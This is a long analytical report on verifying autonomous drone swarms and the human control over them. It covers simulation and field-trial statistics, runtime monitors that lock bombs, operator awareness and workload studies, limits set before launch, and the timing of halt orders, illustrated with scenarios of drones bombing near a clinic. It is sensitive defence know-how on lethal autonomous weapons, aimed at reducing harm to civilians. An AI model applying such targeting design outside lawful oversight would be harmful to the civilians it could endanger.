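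Tests of the cloakroom robots show that a simulation can correctly predict that robots will enter a forbidden zone but underestimate how long they will stay there. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran a simple simulation 1,000 times, a detailed one ten times and physical trials five times, with each run lasting 200 seconds. Robots entered the forbidden zone in all three kinds of test. However, the average time with a robot in the zone was 46 seconds in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in the physical trials. The time with more than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone rose from 11 to 44 seconds. The physical results are rough because there were only five trials, the robots move at random, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds. Still, if the rule had allowed 60 seconds in the zone, the robots would on average have passed in the detailed simulation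 and failed in the physical trials.

Simulations should include units that are only partly broken. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, reports a finding that a robot caused more trouble when it failed partly than when it failed completely. In the earlier example, Drone 5 left the truck to a partner whose bomb release had jammed, but it might have attacked the truck itself if the partner had disappeared. The best test method depends on the fault. *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for checking the emergent behaviour of swarms, recommends physical trials or simulation for a faulty motor, because the physics of a bad wheel is hard to model formally. It recommends probabilistic analysis for questions such as how long robots stay idle.

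Field trials include real radios, wind and sensors, but they are expensive, and researchers rarely run them with groups. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on the control, verification or task management of swarms. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% reported flying more than three aircraft. Companies and armed forces may have done more without publishing it. Verbruggen noted that the outdoor demonstrations known in 2019 assumed good communications and used a simplified environment or a smaller swarm.

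### What a clean record supports

If the two drones fly 300 trial missions without a double attack, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1% per mission. At a 1% rate, the probability of 300 missions without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That rate would still give a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one double attack in 100 missions.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of a failure in 100 missions at that rate |
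|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. The Ukrainian officer's unit had used Swarmer's software a little over a hundred times. Even if all those missions had gone perfectly, they would only show that the failure rate was probably below about 3%. The 100,000 combat missions reported for the software would be far stronger evidence if it were known how many involved joint decisions and what each bomb hit.

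If one of the 300 trials fails, the highest plausible failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Engineers will fix the cause, but they can't then discard the failure and still count the 299 successes, because those trials tested the old software.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real missions. Three hundred flights over the same field in the same weather are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. Simulation makes 30,000 runs practical, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator.

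A group of weapons may fail more often in use than in testing because an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that make it fail. For example, a group might fail in only 1% of conditions but fail every time in those, and an enemy who discovers them will try to bring them about. Testers can ask a separate team to search for such weaknesses. The team's results don't give a failure rate, because it looks for conditions that cause failures instead of choosing conditions at random.

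### Monitors that act during the mission

A monitor is a small, separate program that watches the main software and overrides it if it is about to break a limit. The guidebook calls this runtime assurance. Its advantage is that engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the main software, which may contain a learned policy.

Phillips and colleagues built a monitor to prevent collisions between quadcopters. Every half second, each quadcopter calculates and broadcasts a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds. If a quadcopter receives a box that overlaps its own, it stops and hovers. To test this, the researchers ordered all eight quadcopters to fly to the same point, and none collided.

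The eight quadcopters flew together only six times. None collided, but that count alone supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 40% per flight. The boxes strengthen the case because they deliberately overestimate where a quadcopter could go. But the monitor works only if messages arrive. Each quadcopter sends eight boxes in four seconds, and if each box has an independent 40% chance of getting lost, all eight get lost about once in 1,500 times. Interference can easily block eight messages in a row, so the real risk may be much higher. In the later flights, the slowest messages took up to 2.8 seconds, which leaves little more than a second to brake. The quadcopters' computers could in theory handle a group of 3,968, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail well before that.

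This monitor does not affect whom a group attacks. A similar one could check whether a drone is inside an approved area, but a monitor meant to prevent attacks on civilians would have to recognise civilians, probably with the same kind of software it was supposed to check.

The two drones at the clinic need only a simple monitor. It keeps a drone's bomb locked until the other drone confirms its claim, and it permanently locks the bomb of any drone that confirms a claim. The drones can't both attack, however many messages are late or lost, because each would need confirmation from the other, and a drone that gives confirmation can no longer attack. However, the launcher may survive if one drone's radio is dead, or if both drones claim at once and neither confirms the other's claim.

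### When a passed test stops counting

Now the commander adds a third drone with the same software. The first two find the launcher and both claim it. The third confirms both claims, and two bombs fall next to the clinic. The proof was correct but covered only two drones. To prevent this, the monitor would have to require confirmation from every other drone, which means more messages and more occasions when no drone attacks.

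The meaning of a requirement can depend on the size of the group. Under the cloakroom specification, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds. This allows up to four robots to do so in a swarm of 50, but none in the swarm of five that Abeywickrama and colleagues tested.

| What changes | How the result can stop being true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
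| Setting | More messages get lost in a town than over open fields | Measurements on site, simulations with the new values, some field trials |
| Software | After an update, one drone forgets its confirmations when it restarts | Proofs about the changed code, all earlier group tests, tests of any new behaviour |
| Size | A third drone confirms two claims | Model checking and simulation at the new size, tests of the radio network |
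| Partners | Another maker's drone sends "confirmed" to mean only "message received" | Joint tests of the combinations that will fly together |

Testing and retesting every combination of systems can take thousands of missions. Drones from five manufacturers can form 26 different combinations of two or more makes, and 300 trials of each would take 7,800 missions. If one manufacturer updates its software, the 15 combinations that include its drones need new trials. An army can reduce the work by allowing only a few combinations to fly. CNAS recommends that the armed services share simulation tools so that developers discover conflicts early. It also recommends that testers certify which systems can work together.

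Users can also change how a weapon is used without telling the testers. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The guidebook predicts similar improvisation with autonomous systems, where there may be no crew to notice that the new use doesn't work.

A weapon that does well in tests may still be too risky to field. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, an American munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It tested well, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or on longer missions.

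### What military policy requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the guidebook reproduces its testing clauses. These clauses require realistic tests, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Later changes to a weapon require further tests to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new operating states the changes create, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order additional tests of each state. Some changes may require new operational tests of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing.

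The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to consider each AI model in a system as well as the models' combined results. It also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The guidebook, which is only advisory, says that testers need to check whether systems built independently by different developers are compatible and can work as a team.

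On paper, this covers most of what can go wrong between the two drones. But the directive's testing clauses set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so they don't settle whether 300 missions are enough. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it leaves out the joint decisions that are hardest to explain. The directive still applies to those decisions, but testers have less guidance on how to comply.

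Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This disagreement matters less for testing than for other rules, because the directive's testing requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

A 2023 political declaration, endorsed by 58 states, calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. Russia, China and India have not endorsed it. A state bound by Article 36 has to review a new weapon anyway, and Verbruggen points out that this duty already applies during development. The complete group may not exist at that stage, so a reviewer who approves a pair of prototypes will have to do another review when the army buys 20.

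### Whether anyone can verify emergent behaviour

There is a serious argument that nobody can predict all of a group's emergent behaviour before it is used. The behaviour isn't written into any unit, so testers can't find it by checking the code, and no general method can predict the long-term behaviour of every group. The directive's wording is awkward for the same reason, since testers can hardly plan an analysis of behaviour nobody has anticipated. They can only run the group in many different conditions and record anything they didn't expect.

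However, verifying one property is much easier than predicting everything a group will do. Nobody programmed the cloakroom robots to enter the zone by the fire exit, yet model checking, simulation and physical trials all showed that they did. The lock on the two drones' bombs works whatever their route or software, even if the software is a learned policy that no engineer can explain, provided it cannot bypass the lock.

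These guarantees cover only what somebody thought to forbid, in groups like the ones tested. The guidebook recommends continued testing after fielding because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. A manufacturer's statement that "the swarm is safe" is too vague for a reviewer to check, unlike a statement that no two drones will bomb the same target, given with the largest group size, the software versions and the radio conditions for which it holds.

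## Measuring what the operator understands

A group of drones can pass every test and still attack people it should have spared, because its operator misread the situation. Suppose the stretcher-bearers have reached the trench, and the operator recalls the first bomber to stop the attack. The drones' software treats that bomber as lost and sends the second one instead. Every drone has worked as designed, and the operator knew exactly what the group was doing, but didn't know that recalling the first bomber would send the second.

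To make a lawful decision, an operator has to know what the group is doing, what it will do next and what an order would change. Psychologists call much of this situation awareness. Endsley's standard definition is perceiving the relevant things in the environment, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Foreseeing the effect of an order is harder, because the operator has to compare what would happen with the order and without it.

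### Questions during a pause

One way to find out what operators know is to ask them when they can't look. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers pause a task, blank the screen and ask about the situation. For the trench, the questions might look like this:

| What the operator must know | Question while the screen is blank | Where testers get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
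| What the group is doing | Which bomber has the task, and who is in the trench? | The simulator's record at the pause |
| What it will do next | Where will each bomber be in ten seconds? | The simulation, once it continues |
| What an order would change | If you recall the first bomber, will the group still attack? | Two runs from the same moment, one with the order and one without |

If the drones make random choices, testers need many runs for the last question.

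In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) used the technique with 31 people, who each used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target. The participants marked hazards that the robots could not detect, and swiped across the screen to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. Each task lasted five minutes and had two pauses with 14 questions each. They also rated their own awareness after every task.

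In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly also got their robots closer to the target (r = −0.61 between score and remaining distance). Their self-ratings did not correlate significantly with distance. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that measured and self-rated awareness rise together, but they report a correlation of −0.51 between the two. Unless the minus sign is a mistake, people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower.

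Part of the problem is how the self-rating questionnaire is scored. The score is understanding − (demand − supply), where "supply" includes how alert and focused a person feels. An operator who concentrates hard on the wrong drone therefore gets a higher score. Practice can also raise confidence without raising knowledge. With two of the three kinds of hazard, participants rated their understanding higher on the second attempt, but their overall scores on the questions did not change significantly. A reviewer should give little weight to operators who say after a training course that they now understand the system.

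### Recognising and predicting group behaviour

Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested whether people can tell what a swarm is doing by watching it (details are in Walker (2017), *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*). In videos of up to 20 seconds, 72 online participants watched 2,048 simulated robots gather at a point, flock in one direction or spread out, while some moved at random. After each correct answer, more of the robots moved at random the next time that behaviour appeared. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random. Gathering was the easiest to recognise, and watching for longer clearly helped only with flocking.

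At that level, about 300 robots were carrying out the behaviour and more than 1,700 were not. People are evidently very good at finding a pattern, but a commander also needs to notice the exceptions. A commander may correctly see that the drones are gathering over the approved area but miss the few heading for the village. Several participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the whole picture, which makes a stray drone hard to find.

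Participants did worst when all the robots moved at random, so they sometimes saw a pattern where there was none. An operator who makes the same mistake might believe that a group is carrying out an order when it is not.

Predicting is harder than recognising. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), 26 people watched a simulated swarm of 256 robots and drew the area they thought it would occupy at the end of a 30-second run. The score was the area shared by the drawing and the actual swarm, divided by the total area they covered together. For example, if the swarm fills a square and someone draws a square of the same size but a third of its width too far to one side, the score is 50%.

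Participants averaged about 51% when they could see every robot's position and heading. They did equally well when the display showed only the swarm's centre, an ellipse around all the robots and another around the middle half. They scored 45–47% when it showed only a few selected robots. For flocking, predictions made in the first half of the run, which would give a commander the most time to act, scored only 25%. In the example, that score means missing by 60% of the square's width.

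The summary display needs 34 numbers per update and the full display needs 768, a great advantage for the summary when jamming leaves little radio capacity. Most participants still preferred the full display, so their preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. However, the task only required them to predict the outline of the whole swarm. An ellipse doesn't show which drone carries the heavy charge, and a commander may need to keep that drone away from a clinic. The participants also gave no orders, so their scores don't show whether they could have foreseen an order's effect.

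*Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023) describes a task closer to losing a radio link. Participants watched a swarm on a screen until it disappeared, then had to estimate how it would continue to move. The swarm's control scheme made little difference to how participants perceived it, so operators may not be able to tell from movement alone which rules a group is following.

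Researchers also discuss these problems in terms of transparency, which is how much of a system's workings people can see while it operates. Verbruggen, citing work by Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams on the transparency of swarms, reports that operators struggle to judge accurately what state a swarm is in and what a command is likely to do. More information does not always help, because an operator who sees every position, message and battery level of 100 drones may take longer to find the information that matters.

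### How many units one person can follow

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. A common estimate is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a unit works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can deal with 60 ÷ 15 = 4 other drones during those 60 seconds, for a total of five.

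The estimate assumes that the drones need attention one after another. If all five find a possible target at the same moment, the last one waits a minute before the operator looks at it. The fan-out falls to four if remembering what each drone was doing takes another five seconds, and to two if the operator needs a minute to check each target for civilians. An operator may therefore be able to fly five drones but make careful decisions about attacks for only two. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that no single number fits all cases.

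This limit does not apply to orders given to the group as a whole. *Human swarm interaction overview* (Kolling, 2017) classifies control methods by whether the operator's effort stays constant, grows in proportion to the number of robots, or grows faster. Effort can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate the robots with each other, since 20 robots form 190 pairs. It stays constant if one order, such as "search the eastern field", is enough for any number of robots.

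*Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) reports an experiment in which online participants used up to 500 simulated particles to push an object through a maze. They were fastest with about 130 particles, and between 50 and 500 their times rose only gradually on either side of that number. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich propose that people steer a swarm's collective patterns, because it is difficult to influence a swarm through individual robots. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the operator marks regions of interest and the robots divide up the exploration. The developers expected this to reduce the operator's mental effort but had not yet measured whether it did.

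An operator who commands the drones as a group has less detail about what each one does. An order to search the field doesn't determine which drone flies over the farmhouse, and the operator who gave the order may not know. If it matters which drone does, the operator has to command the drones individually, and the fan-out limit applies again.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

In November 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final field exercise of its OFFSET programme at Fort Campbell, where single commanders directed drones and ground robots through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the two commanders of one team in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an attempt to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles at the same exercise.

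The commander wore a virtual reality headset, loaded a mission plan and gave orders, such as to watch a building. Software could choose the vehicles for each order. On one shift, 91 real vehicles were ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a program used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

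But the overload was concentrated in difficult moments. The longest stretch lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders. On another day, a commander was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds while trying to work out how many vehicles were active, out of action or in need of new batteries. If a drone had proposed a target during those minutes, it would not have helped that the workload was normal 97% of the time.

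The estimates are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The commanders' own ratings were usually lower than the estimates, for instance 39 out of 100 when the program estimated 61. Either could be wrong, because stress raises the heart rate and a busy person may not notice how busy they are.

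Even a perfect measure of workload would not measure understanding. One commander recalled a period when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date and the team carried on giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 300 metres from the position shown on the display. These commanders knew that the display was wrong, but an operator who didn't might have felt relaxed and scored low on workload while being mistaken about where the drones were.

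The limit on individual control mattered again when safety depended on which vehicles took off. The software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks. At one point, a commander who had directed dozens of vehicles through group orders had to pick out simulated drones one by one and launch only those, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff. The commander named this as one of the situations that had caused overload.

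The exercise is good evidence that one expert can keep about 100 vehicles at work, but much weaker evidence about lawful attacks. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, and colleagues changed the batteries, monitored safety and relayed instructions. The "enemies" and "civilians" were printed tags that a computer could look up in a table, so nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload. Speaking about delivery drones in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step and not a final solution.

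In combat, the number of drones also changes. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with when the number had stayed constant, they tended to rate the workload the same or higher after a small decrease, and the same or lower after a small increase. These differences faded when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after increases. The effects were modest, and with four colours a guess is right a quarter of the time. Still, losing drones one by one may reduce an operator's workload less than expected, so a trial should include losses.

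### Whether trust matches performance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when there is evidence against it. Verbruggen describes operators on a "mental autopilot", who neglect doubt and conflicting information. The opposite mistake is to distrust a system that works. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) warns that artificial intelligence makes both mistakes more likely.

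An overall success rate can hide automation bias. Suppose a group of weapons proposes 100 targets, of which 95 are lawful. One operator approves all of them and is right 95 times. Another rejects four of the five unlawful targets but also four of the lawful ones, and is also right 95 times. The second operator prevents four unlawful attacks, while the first changes none of the group's decisions. Testers therefore have to report both how many wrong proposals the operator caught and how many right ones the operator rejected.

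The commanders who rejected the white Chevrolet pickups in the Swarm Forge trial caught some wrong proposals, but it is unclear from the published account whether they approved other wrong ones. As in trials of the group itself, a few cases are weak evidence. An operator who catches all five wrong proposals in a test could still plausibly miss up to 45% in the long run, compared with about 5% for one who catches 60 out of 60. Wrong proposals should also be rare in the test, because an operator who finds that every second proposal is wrong will check much more carefully than one who has just seen 50 good ones.

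In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 online volunteers watched simulated missions, decided whether a fault had occurred and which robots were faulty, and rated their trust in the swarm and in particular robots. Asking about both makes sense because an operator may be right to trust the swarm but wrong to trust the one drone that is about to attack. A trust rating is useful only when compared with the robots' actual condition. If an operator's trust stays at 6 out of 7 after a drone's camera has failed, the problem is that the operator hasn't noticed, and a high average rating would hide this.

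People may also base their trust on the wrong things. Verbruggen cites a study by Nam and colleagues of trust in swarms with different levels of autonomy. It found that operators often rely on a swarm's physical characteristics, although these do not always indicate how well it is performing. Drones in a tidy formation could all be heading for the wrong building. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) describes a study in which 90 online observers watched different swarm behaviours. It tested whether some behaviours looked warmer or more competent, and whether this influenced which robots people would choose as teammates. A reviewer should keep such impressions separate from evidence that the robots are competent.

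Walker reports earlier findings that greater transparency can increase trust in an automated system but reduce reliance on it. Lower reliance is an improvement only if operators are rejecting bad proposals rather than good ones.

### When the display leaves out the relevant fact

Suppose the software recognises only soldiers, vehicles and weapons, and the display shows only what the software recognises. The stretcher-bearers in the trench are none of these, so they don't appear. The operator sees an enemy position and two bombers on their way, and can answer every question about the screen correctly without knowing that the stretcher-bearers are there.

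Any display for a large group has to leave things out. Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that what operators see has already been filtered, scored and ranked, and that the designers' choices affect what operators can notice and care about. The commanders' display in OFFSET automatically filtered out all but the most relevant objects that the vehicles found, although the commanders could switch on the rest. Such filtering is helpful as long as the designers have foreseen what will be relevant.

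Testers can check for this by asking operators about the simulated world rather than the screen. They should place stretcher-bearers in the simulated trench and ask who is there. If most operators miss them, the designers have to change the display. Telling operators to pay more attention won't help, because they can't notice what the display doesn't show.

Operators can misunderstand the buttons as much as the display. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems, the naval Aegis, whose commanders set its limits for each mission, and the land-based Patriot, whose operators choose between pre-programmed modes. Someone who selects a mode has to know what its designers meant it to do. For example, an operator who presses "recall" might assume that it ends the attack, when the designers meant it only to make one drone return.

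Adding explanations to the display may help, but Puscas cautions that they make the interaction more complex and can compromise human control. In the ten seconds before a bomb falls, the message "two people not identified" would probably be more useful to the operator than a chart of how the software classified each person.

### From volunteers to soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or people living near a university. Their results apply best to soldiers where they concern basic perception, because there is no obvious reason why military training would make a stray drone among 2,000 easy to see. Comparisons between displays are also likely to carry over better than absolute scores. If a summary and a full display work equally well for volunteers, that is a good reason to try both with soldiers, but the 51% accuracy is a poor guide to what a trained operator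 would achieve.

Soldiers might do better or worse than the volunteers. They would have more practice, but they might also be frightened, short of sleep and under orders to hurry. Volunteers who named the wrong colour had harmed nobody and could move on to the next clip. The OFFSET commanders worked long days in a cold building with real vehicles, but there were only two of them, both developers, so they can't represent the soldiers who would use a finished system.

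A reviewer should ask for tests with soldiers from the units that will use the weapon, after the training those units will receive. The tests should use the real display and the largest group of drones the army plans to fly, and include lost drones, late position reports and the end of a long shift. Twenty operators could each judge 60 proposed targets, three of them wrong. That would give 60 judgments of wrong proposals, but fewer than 60 independent tests, because a careless operator may miss all three. During pauses, testers would ask the operators about the trench, what will happen in the next few seconds and what effect an order would have.

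International humanitarian law doesn't specify a pass mark, so the reviewer has to set one before seeing the results. The report should give the results for each operator and for the hardest minutes, as well as the averages. The army should repeat the tests when an update changes the display or how the drones divide their work. Workload and trust ratings can help explain a poor result, but they can't replace the test questions.

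A poor result can be a reason to change the controls rather than add training. If operators keep expecting that recalling the first bomber will stop the attack, a single order that recalls both would be safer.

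## Checking whether people can limit and stop the group

A single order recalling both bombers would help the operator at the trench only if it reached the bombers before they released their bombs. An assessor should begin with the limits that people set before launch, because those don't depend on a quick reaction or a working radio.

### Limits set before launch

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of human control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC. People can limit the weapon itself by restricting its targets, effects, and area and time of operation, and by building in fail-safes. They can control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people would have to combine all three in any foreseeable use.

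Boulanin and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons in general. A group of drones can do something the commander never meant to allow, even if every drone stays within its own limit.

| Limit on each drone | What the group could still do | Limit on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only rocket launchers | Five drones accept a sixth drone's mistaken label | Each drone must identify the launcher with its own sensors |
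| Stay within 500 metres of the lead drone | The permitted area moves whenever the leader does | All drones stay inside one boundary fixed on the map |
| Attack for at most ten minutes after take-off | Six drones that take off ten minutes apart attack for an hour | All attacks end at the same time |
| Drop one bomb | Twenty drones drop 20 bombs | At most three bombs in total, and one near the clinic |

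The limit on identification helps less than it seems if all the drones run the same recognition software, because they may all make the same mistake.

A cap on total strikes is hard to enforce if the drones keep count by radio, because a late message can lead to one bomb too many, as in the double attack near the clinic. A safer way to enforce a cap of three is to load three permissions into the drones before launch, each of which unlocks one bomb. A drone may pass its permission to another drone only after erasing its own copy. If the message is lost, the permission is lost too, so the group drops fewer bombs than the commander allowed but never more.

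People already control the surroundings of some weapons by declaring exclusion zones at sea or putting barriers and warning signs around anti-vehicle mines. A group can make this much harder by covering more ground. If each of 20 drones searches a different square kilometre, somebody has to keep civilians out of all 20 until the last drone has finished. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that this is always possible in populated areas. They add that such measures never relieve a commander of the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful.

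A person supervising a weapon may choose every target, pick targets from the weapon's list, approve the weapon's choice, or only have a chance to veto it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people approve or pick targets without really thinking about them, the weapon is in effect autonomous. In a group, another drone may also take over an attack after the operator has approved it. An operator who agrees to an attack on the launcher by a drone with a light charge has not necessarily agreed to one by a replacement drone, which may carry a heavy charge. The approval should therefore specify the target, the largest permitted charge and when it expires.

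Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which assigns one person to each vehicle and each payload, plus one safety officer. For 20 drones with one payload each, that makes 41 people. Armies are unlikely to buy a swarm that needs so many, and the formula probably overestimates the staff needed for a group that coordinates itself. But Murphy and Burke also found that one person can't watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine's condition at the same time, a difficulty that remains when drones cooperate.

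### Steering a group in flight

Verbruggen describes four ways to steer a swarm after launch. The most common on the battlefield will probably be switching between ready-made behaviours, such as "search", "attack" and "return". The US Naval Postgraduate School has been developing "playbooks" of such behaviours. A short list is easy to review, because testers can try every switch from one behaviour to another. But the designers have to write the list without knowing the situation operators will face. If stretcher-bearers have reached the western end of the trench, an operator who has only "attack" and "return" can't confine the attack to the eastern end.

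An operator can also change a parameter, such as the distance at which drones react to each other. In the earlier example of three drones, drone C drifted away because it was just outside the 100-metre range. Raising the range to 150 metres within the first eight seconds would bring C back into the group, but doing so a minute later would have no effect. Because such effects are hard to predict, designers mostly set the parameters during development.

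People can also direct a single unit, which the others may follow or react to. Continuous remote control of that unit requires a fast link and constant updates. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a swarm through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog. They did better and found the work less demanding when they chose preset manoeuvres than when they drove the helper directly. But the swarm split into smaller groups when its members were only weakly attracted to each other, and participants asked to be able to take direct control when this happened.

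Finally, an operator can alter the signals that the units respond to, for example by placing virtual beacons that attract them. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, studied how much influence such beacons should have. Their simulated robots explored an area and then settled together on one site, as honeybees do when choosing a nest. In one simulation, traps unknown to the operator surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong beacons, which also called robots out of their base.

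Ashcraft and colleagues then asked 36 people to guide 100 robots to the best site. Some could place eight beacons at a time and others only one. When the map was accurate, people with one beacon succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and people with eight in only 6, partly because too many beacons can keep the swarm from settling anywhere. When the map gave the wrong quality for most sites, people with eight beacons succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and people with one in 7. The people with eight beacons had explored more and were more likely to find the errors. These results suggest that the right amount of influence depends on how much the operator knows, but the figures are rough because each condition had only 12 runs.

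The researchers also tried a program that controlled how much influence the operator had. It beat both fixed settings when software simulated the operator, but did worst with human operators. With them, it succeeded in 18 of 36 runs, compared with 25 and 22 for the fixed settings. A manufacturer that has tested a safeguard only with simulated operators therefore has weak evidence that it will work with real ones.

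These participants could only make some sites more attractive to the robots. They could not forbid a site, so this kind of control would be a poor way to protect people in a trench. Verbruggen reports that some researchers doubt whether an operator could abort the mission of an emergent swarm that behaved dangerously. A halt order should therefore go directly to every drone and lock its bomb, without depending on how the drones react to each other.

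### When an early order does harm

When an operator notices a problem in a swarm, it can be better to wait before correcting it, because a new order may interrupt the units while they are still coordinating. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. With most machines, it is better to correct a problem immediately.

Waiting before giving an order can save time. For example, a group is flying towards a point 100 metres away and covers a tenth of the remaining distance every second, so it slows down as it approaches. The operator now wants it to stop at 50 metres instead. If the operator gives the order at once, the group takes 38 seconds to get within a metre of the new point. If the operator waits seven seconds, the group has flown 52 metres and needs only another eight seconds to get within a metre of the new point, for a total of 15 seconds.

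Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, whose equations resemble the rule in this example, and gave a method for calculating the best moment for an order. In a later experiment, described in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to approximate the best timing for redirecting a swarm from one formation to another. Displays showing the swarm's progress towards agreement could help them.

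Early orders can also split a swarm. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets. Whenever a person ordered a new direction, each robot received it with a random error. The robots corrected these errors by averaging their direction with their neighbours' every two seconds, but they could sense neighbours only within four metres. Two robots that start two metres apart with errors of 40 degrees in opposite directions move out of sensing range after about three seconds. That leaves time for one round of averaging, and a large swarm usually needs several. Every new order introduces new errors, so the swarm could split again.

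Walker and colleagues compared runs without delay to runs in which every message took ten seconds each way. With the delay, people gave about 18 direction orders instead of 28, and the robots stayed about a third better connected on the researchers' measure, but people found an average of 16.7 targets instead of 19.9. When the delay remained but the display predicted where the robots would be, people found 18.9, not significantly different from the result without delay.

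Walker and colleagues see considerable support for neglect benevolence in these results, but the results show a more cohesive swarm, not a more successful search. The participants also waited because of the delay, not because anyone told them to. Since the delay gave them old information too, the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of old information. Whether human steering helps or harms evidently depends on the conditions. In a different search task, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human Swarm Interaction*, found that simple autonomous swarms did better than human operators in open terrain, while the operators adapted better to obstacles.

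Operators trained to let a swarm settle before interfering may hesitate to stop an attack when, for example, stretcher-bearers appear. To prevent this, stopping the attack and moving the drones should be separate commands. Locking the bombs requires no agreement among the drones and can't split the group, so the operator should do it immediately, but the order to turn back can wait until the drones are ready for it.

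### Ten seconds and 20 drones

The operator still has to send the halt order in time. Suppose a drone makes its final run over 200 metres at 20 metres per second, which takes 10 seconds. The stretcher-bearers come into view just as the run begins. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice them and 4 to decide, and the order takes 3 seconds to reach the drone. The order therefore arrives after 11 seconds, one second after the attack.

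A faster radio link would help only a little. Halving the transmission time cuts the total to 9.5 seconds, but people's reaction times vary. If 9.5 seconds is an average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the order still comes too late in about 40% of cases. Lengthening the final run to 300 metres gives the operator 15 seconds, but it also gives the enemy more time to shoot the drone down. If the stretcher-bearers appear five seconds into a 200-metre run, no realistic improvement in the link will make the order arrive in time.

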